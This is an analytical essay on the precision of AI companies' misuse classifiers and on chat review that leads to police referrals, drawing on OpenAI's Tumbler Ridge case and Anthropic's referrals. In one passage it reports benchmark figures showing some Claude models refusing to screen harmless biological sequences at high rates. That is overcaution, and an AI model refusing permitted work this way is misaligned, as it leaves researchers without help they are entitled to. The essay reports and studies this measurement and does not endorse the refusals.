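A misuse classifier's false positives are mainly people whose work resembles misuse, whereas a DNA profile matches unrelated people more or less at random. A security researcher who asks how to exploit a weakness in a program so they can fix it, or a biologist who asks about a toxin so they can treat people exposed to it, can ask the same question as an attacker.

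When OpenAI introduced its cyber classifiers, it acknowledged that they might affect "developers and security professionals doing cybersecurity-related work" while it calibrated them. In the system card, OpenAI likewise says that some important and valuable uses of GPT-5.3-Codex are likely to be flagged. Neither statement includes the number of people affected.

Individual complaints are harder to assess. In February 2026, a paying user who said they had already verified themselves with OpenAI posted a log showing that the older GPT-5.2 had answered in place of GPT-5.3-Codex (*GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?*, 2026). The log doesn't show why, so a classifier may not have been responsible. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a guide on a programmer's blog, advises people who think they have been wrongly flagged to check which model is answering them. If users have to check this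 themselves, some will never learn that they were flagged and so can't complain.

In a more systematic test, *BioFirewall* (2026) measured how often models refused to screen biological sequences for danger, using 100 harmless sequences and 100 stand-ins for toxins. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 37 of the harmless sequences and 57 of the stand-ins, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18 and 71, respectively, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. Treated as a flag, a refusal has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 for Sonnet and 3.9 for Opus.

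These refusals are not account flags, and they may come from the models' training instead of a separate classifier. But the refusal rates of 18% and 37% are hundreds of times higher than the 0.05% of queries that Anthropic's classifiers flagged in ordinary traffic. Someone who works with biological sequences all day could have requests blocked far more often than the average customer.

Even two large collections of ordinary conversations can give different refusal rates. Cunningham and colleagues set one version of their classifier to refuse 0.1% of exchanges in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The same version refused 0.038% of Anthropic's own traffic.

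### Growth that brings in different people

The overall q is an average over the groups in the pool, weighted by their size:

q = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + …

Here w₁ is the share of innocent users who belong to the first group, q₁ is now that group's false-flag probability, and the other subscripts refer to the other groups in the same way. Suppose a company has a million innocent users, of whom 10,000 are security professionals, and its cyber monitor wrongly flags 5% of the professionals and 0.01% of the others. It then produces 500 false flags among the professionals and 99 among everyone else, so the professionals receive 83% of the false flags although they are 1% of innocent users.

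The number of new users is a poor guide to the number of new false flags. If the company gains nine million ordinary users and no new professionals, the pool becomes ten times as large, but false flags rise only from 599 to 1,499. If it instead gains 10,000 professionals, the pool grows by 1% and false flags rise from 599 to 1,099.

Precision can rise as the pool grows. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of misusers and has a precision of 12% when there are 100 of them. If the company then gains nine million ordinary users, precision falls to 5% if the number of misusers stays at 100, but rises to 35% if it grows to 1,000.

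### What verification changes

OpenAI addresses the problem of look-alikes with a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Anyone logged in to GPT-5.3-Codex could use its advanced cyber abilities at first, but people who often used them for high-risk work had to verify their identity to keep access. The programme covers work such as testing a client's defences, taking malware apart to study it, and cryptographic research. OpenAI also has an invitation-only programme for security teams that need more capable or permissive models.

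In the example with a million innocent users, suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 professionals verify themselves and the monitor stops flagging them for high-risk work. False flags among the remaining users drop from 599 to 199. If none of the 100 misusers gets through verification, the monitor still finds 80 of them, and its precision rises from 12% to 29%. The base rate among unverified users hardly changes, because 8,000 people are less than 1% of the pool. Precision improves almost entirely because q falls from 0.06% to 0.02%.

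The base rate does change among people who do high-risk security work without verification. This group used to have 100 misusers for every 10,000 professionals, and now has 100 for every 2,000. The chance that a flagged member is a misuser therefore rises from 14% to 44%. This is useful to OpenAI but bad for innocent students and hobbyists who have not verified, perhaps because they don't want to give the company an identity document. They now look much more suspicious, although they have done nothing different.

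The verified group needs a different rule. If two misusers got through verification, the old monitor would flag one or both of them along with about 400 of the 8,000 verified professionals, so almost everyone flagged for high-risk work would be a legitimate professional. OpenAI allows verified users to do such work, but those who frequently seek help with harmful actions still face warnings and can lose access.

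An identity check probably deters some misusers, because they would have to give their own name or steal someone else's, but it doesn't show what a user intends to do. How much the check helps depends on how many professionals join and how many misusers get through, and OpenAI gives neither number in its descriptions of the programme.

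## Chats flagged for violence and reported to the police

When an AI company wrongly flags someone for misuse, that person is usually refused an answer or loses their account. If the flag is for violence, the company may also give the person's details to the police, who may then come to their home. But a company that doesn't report a correct flag may leave other people in danger, and OpenAI has been accused of this since a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026.

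### The account OpenAI banned before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. DW reports that she then went to a secondary school, where she killed five children and a teacher before taking her own life.

OpenAI's automated system flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025, and the company banned it. Her chats had raised concern about possible violent intentions, and staff considered telling the police, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a law firm's critical account based on Wall Street Journal reporting, adds that about a dozen employees reviewed the chats and some wanted to contact the police, but the company's leaders decided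 against it. OpenAI said the activity did not meet its threshold for a referral. It contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police only after the attack, as the force confirmed in MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*.

The first stage of screening worked. The automated system flagged a user, out of hundreds of millions, who later killed eight people. OpenAI missed the case at the second stage, when people decided whether it was serious enough to report to the police.

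The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT either. After the police released her name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching returning users had missed.

### The old and the new criteria

Under its earlier policy, which Al-Sibai quoted in Futurism, OpenAI might tell the police if reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister on 26 February that reviewers in June 2025 had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

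O'Leary wrote that the criteria were now more flexible. A user who posed a risk of imminent violence could meet them without discussing the target, means and timing in a chat. Mental health and behavioural experts helped to assess difficult cases. Under these criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account to the police. The revision seems to have started before the shooting, since she dated the work with outside experts to "several months ago".

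The standard has changed little. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) still required "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The main change is how much a user has to reveal before reviewers can conclude that the risk exists. The word "imminent" still fits the Tumbler Ridge case poorly, because the attack came nearly eight months after the ban.

O'Leary was also judging the account with hindsight. She did not say in her letter how many other accounts from June 2025 OpenAI would have reported to the police under the new criteria, and that number is needed to judge whether the old bar was too high. If the total were 1,000 and only one of the owners ever attacked anyone, OpenAI would have had to report 999 harmless people along with the future killer.

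### One referral per six million users

OpenAI disclosed on 30 October that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not say which countries the referrals went to, how many led to arrests or charges, or how the total compared with earlier quarters.

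OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). That makes about one referral per 6 million users. Even if every referral was a mistake, the false-referral probability for the quarter was only about one in 6 million.

The referral rate of one in 6 million users doesn't measure precision. If 180 of the 200 referred users were dangerous, OpenAI wrongly reported one user in 60 million, and precision was 90%. If only 20 were dangerous, it wrongly reported one in 6.7 million, and precision was 10%. Both are consistent with what OpenAI has published. A police officer who took "one in 6 million" as the chance that a referred user was harmless would be committing the prosecutor's fallacy.

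OpenAI said the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news reports. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida, and the other was about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The authorities held the farmer for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty. These reports can't be used to estimate the precision of 200 referrals, because there are only two, the company chose them, and one of the cases is disputed.

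OpenAI may publish more figures. It has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, and further reports every six months. It has promised "relevant data" but has not said which figures it will publish.

### A threat, a joke or a diary entry

Anthropic also reports users to the police, and three cases became public in the second half of 2026. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a case in San Francisco. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) covers one in Florida, and *앤트로픽 AI 쓰다가⋯남양주 살던 40대, 美 FBI에 정보 넘어간 사연은?* (Kim, 2026) covers one in South Korea.

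| Place and date | Alleged threat | User's explanation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, August | To kill Anthropic's chief executive | He was joking | No arrest or charge by 4 September |
| Florida, 26 September | To "shoot up" a sheriff's office | She uses AI like a diary | Arrest and a felony charge |
| Namyangju, 24 November | To blow up Anthropic's headquarters | An answer had made him angry | Police found no explosives and closed the case at the scene |

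Whether these referrals were correct depends on what counts as a true case. If a true case is a user who wrote a threat, all three referrals were probably correct. The Florida charge is for making a written threat of a mass shooting or terrorism, so a conviction would not necessarily mean that the woman had intended to shoot anyone. In South Korea, police were still considering whether the law covers words written to a chatbot and not posted in public, according to a report by the broadcaster MBC cited in Lin and Yang (2026), *惊动FBI！韩国男子对AI扬言“炸Anthropic总部”，韩警方上门排查*.

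Precision is much harder to measure if a true case instead means someone who would have attacked. Users' explanations don't settle it, because someone with real plans would also have reason to say they were joking. The absence of an attack after a police visit doesn't settle it either, because the visit may have prevented one. A DNA laboratory can test its method on samples whose source it knows, but nobody has a comparable set of chats from people who would have become violent if the police had left them alone.

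Two of the three threats were against Anthropic itself, so the company was a possible victim and also decided whether to call the police. It had reason to be careful. A few days after the San Francisco user wrote his messages, guards stopped a man in Anthropic's lobby who said an executive would be killed. But outsiders can't check whether the company applies the same standard to threats against other people. Its privacy policy permits disclosure when the company believes in good faith that it is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm, and Brinsa found no published threshold for making such disclosures.

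### How reviewers change the odds

Companies screen chats for violence in stages, much as they do for cyberattacks and weapons. At OpenAI, automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained staff then assess it in context. They dismiss some flags, ban some users and pass the most serious cases to a deeper investigation, which may end in a referral to the police.

None of the error rates are public, so the following figures are invented. Suppose 100 of the 1.2 billion users will seriously hurt someone unless they are stopped. The automated stage flags 80 of them and one in 10,000 of everyone else. Reviewers then uphold all 80 correct flags and one in 1,000 of the false ones.

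| Stage | False cases | True cases | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| After automated screening | 120,000 | 80 | 0.07% |
| After human review | 120 | 80 | 40% |

The company now makes 200 referrals, and three in five are wrong, even though the two stages together provide very strong evidence. The likelihood ratio is 8,000 for the automated flag and 1,000 for the review, so together they multiply the odds that a user is dangerous by 8 million. Those odds were only 1 to 12 million for a random user, so they end at 2 to 3.

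Precision depends heavily on the reviewers. If they wrongly referred one false case in 100, that would be 1,200 harmless people, and precision would be 6%. If they referred one in 10,000, it would be 12 people, and precision would be 87%. Precision depends just as much on the number of dangerous users. With ten dangerous users instead of 100, the original reviewers would refer eight true cases and 120 false ones, and precision would again be 6%.

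The assumption that reviewers keep every true case is optimistic, as Tumbler Ridge showed. If they dropped half the true cases, precision would fall to 25%, and the company would report 40 of the 100 dangerous users.

### Reading the chat again, or checking something else

Suppose the company now asks a second reviewer to read the same 200 chats. Some of the 120 false cases would probably mislead this reviewer too, because they already looked convincing to a trained reader. They might include a joke without any sign of irony or a story written in the first person. Almost no false referrals would remain if the second reviewer also passed only one false case in 1,000, but that calculation assumes the two reviewers make mistakes independently.

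If the second reviewer passes 90% of the false cases and all the true ones, 108 false and 80 true cases remain, and precision rises only from 40% to 43%. If the second reviewer also drops 10% of the true cases, precision stays at 40%. Rereading can still correct a careless mistake, and a psychologist may notice something that a general reviewer missed, but neither can tell from the chat whether the user has a gun.

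New evidence can help much more. Suppose the police look for signs of preparation outside the chat, such as a recent weapon purchase, and find them for 60% of the dangerous users but only 5% of the harmless ones.

| Result of the check | False cases | True cases | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of preparation | 6 | 48 | 89% |
| No such signs | 114 | 32 | 22% |

The 1992 Research Council rule on testing further DNA sites relied on the same principle, but here the police can weigh the new evidence together with the chat. They also shouldn't dismiss everyone in the second row, because more than one in five of those users is still dangerous.

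The San Francisco user said he had bought an AR-15 rifle, and the Florida user wrote that she had a new gun. Someone who invents a threat can also invent a gun, so these messages become much stronger evidence if the police can confirm what they say about the guns.

The company itself can sometimes find fresh evidence. OpenAI's reviewers look at patterns of behaviour over time as well as the flagged exchange. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the second account might have given them more evidence, but OpenAI found that account too late.

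But the police can usually check far more than the company can. This is an argument for referring some users who are probably harmless, provided the police treat the referral as a reason to make enquiries. In Namyangju, officers visited the man, assessed him and his home, and closed the case on the spot.

The police may also receive less information than the reviewers had. The Brazilian farmer's lawyer argues that OpenAI handed over only what his client typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is right, investigators could not see what the farmer was responding to, which would make it harder to tell a plan from a fantasy the chatbot had helped develop.

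Further checks inside the company take time. Anthropic told the San Francisco police on a Tuesday morning about messages sent the previous Friday afternoon. If a threat is imminent, another round of review could delay the warning until it is useless.

### What each mistake costs

People wrongly referred may face consequences ranging from a few questions to weeks in custody. A special police unit stood by while officers visited the man in Namyangju. The Brazilian farmer, who may be innocent, lost 54 days of freedom and contact with his son because of a conversation with a chatbot, though these measures may have saved the boy's life if the farmer is guilty.

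Privacy advocates are also concerned about users who are never referred to the police. In the worked example, reviewers read the chats of 120,000 harmless users to refer 200 people. According to Lin and Yang, some lawyers and privacy advocates worry that users discuss their health, families and legal problems without realising that the company may review the conversation. Some South Korean experts fear that investigators will search a suspect's entire chat history and interpret unrelated remarks as signs of planning.

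Monitoring could make violence harder to prevent. ChatGPT is supposed to calm people in distress and direct them to help. If people with violent thoughts stop confiding in it because they fear the police, it can't do either, and the company gets no warning. How often this happens is unknown.

In the Tumbler Ridge shooting, by contrast, eight people were killed and OpenAI had not alerted the police. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for this, and British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW. *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Moon, 2026) reports that the province has since sued the company for failing to notify the authorities.

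The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said that OpenAI had refused to share the attacker's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). The company is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the case (paNOW, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). Without the chats, the public cannot judge whether the decision in June 2025 was reasonable given what the reviewers knew.

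The police have little reason to want a high threshold for reporting chats, since an officer who ignores a real threat will get the blame. After the Florida arrest, Sheriff Carmine Marceno said that when someone uses AI to make a threat, "we have to take that threat seriously". The companies have reasons to fear both missing a real threat and reporting a harmless user. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI tries to detect serious violence while protecting the privacy of the vast majority, who use its tools responsibly. Anthropic defended its report to the San Francisco police as its "safeguards process working as intended".

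A simple calculation shows what they disagree about. Let P be the probability that a user will attack someone unless stopped, and v the chance that a referral would prevent the attack. Let H be the harm an attack does and C the harm of reporting an innocent person. A referral does more good than harm on average if

P / (1 − P) > C / (vH)

Suppose an attack is 1,000 times as harmful as a false referral, and the police prevent one in ten of the attacks they hear about in advance. The company should then report anyone whose odds of being dangerous are better than 1 to 100, a probability of about 1%. If the police prevent only one attack in 50, the threshold rises to odds of 1 to 20, or about 5%.

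Someone who thinks of the victims' families will tend to set H very high, and a privacy advocate will add to C the effect on everyone who no longer feels free to confide in a chatbot. Even for Tumbler Ridge, v is uncertain, because nobody knows whether a referral in June 2025 would have prevented the attack the following February.

### What a lower bar does

When reviewers require less evidence before reporting a user to the police, they report more dangerous users but also more harmless ones. The next table starts again from 80 true and 120,000 false cases after automated screening, but now the reviewers miss some true cases, and how many they miss depends on how much evidence they require. These figures are also invented.

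| Reviewers refer a user who … | True referrals | False referrals | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| states a target, means and time | 20 | 12 | 63% |
| seems likely to act soon, even without such details | 60 | 120 | 33% |
| expresses any wish to hurt someone | 76 | 1,200 | 6% |

A company deciding whether to lower the bar should look at how many of the additional referrals are correct, not at the average for all referrals. Moving from the first rule to the second adds 40 true referrals and 108 false ones, so 27% of those added are correct. Moving from the second to the third adds 16 true referrals and 1,080 false ones, so only 1.5% are correct.

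If the police prevent one attack in ten, both changes are worth making, because 27% and 1.5% are each above the 1% bar. If they prevent one in 50, the bar is 5% and the company should stop at the second rule. The number of referrals may also affect v. A police force that receives 1,276 reports instead of 180 will have less time for each, so the third rule could make the police worse at stopping attackers who would already have been reported under the second.

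A company can also respond in ways that do less harm to innocent people. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced in October that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat in which someone seems fixated on violence, and that it might pause the account after several such chats. A pause only inconveniences a harmless user, so a company can justify it at a much lower probability of danger than a police visit would require. But like the ban in June 2025, it may leave a dangerous person free to use another account, and nobody outside the company learns of the threat.

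OpenAI's more flexible criteria resemble a move from the first rule towards the second. They probably increased both true and false referrals, but it is unclear by how much because OpenAI has not published a referral count for any quarter before the change.
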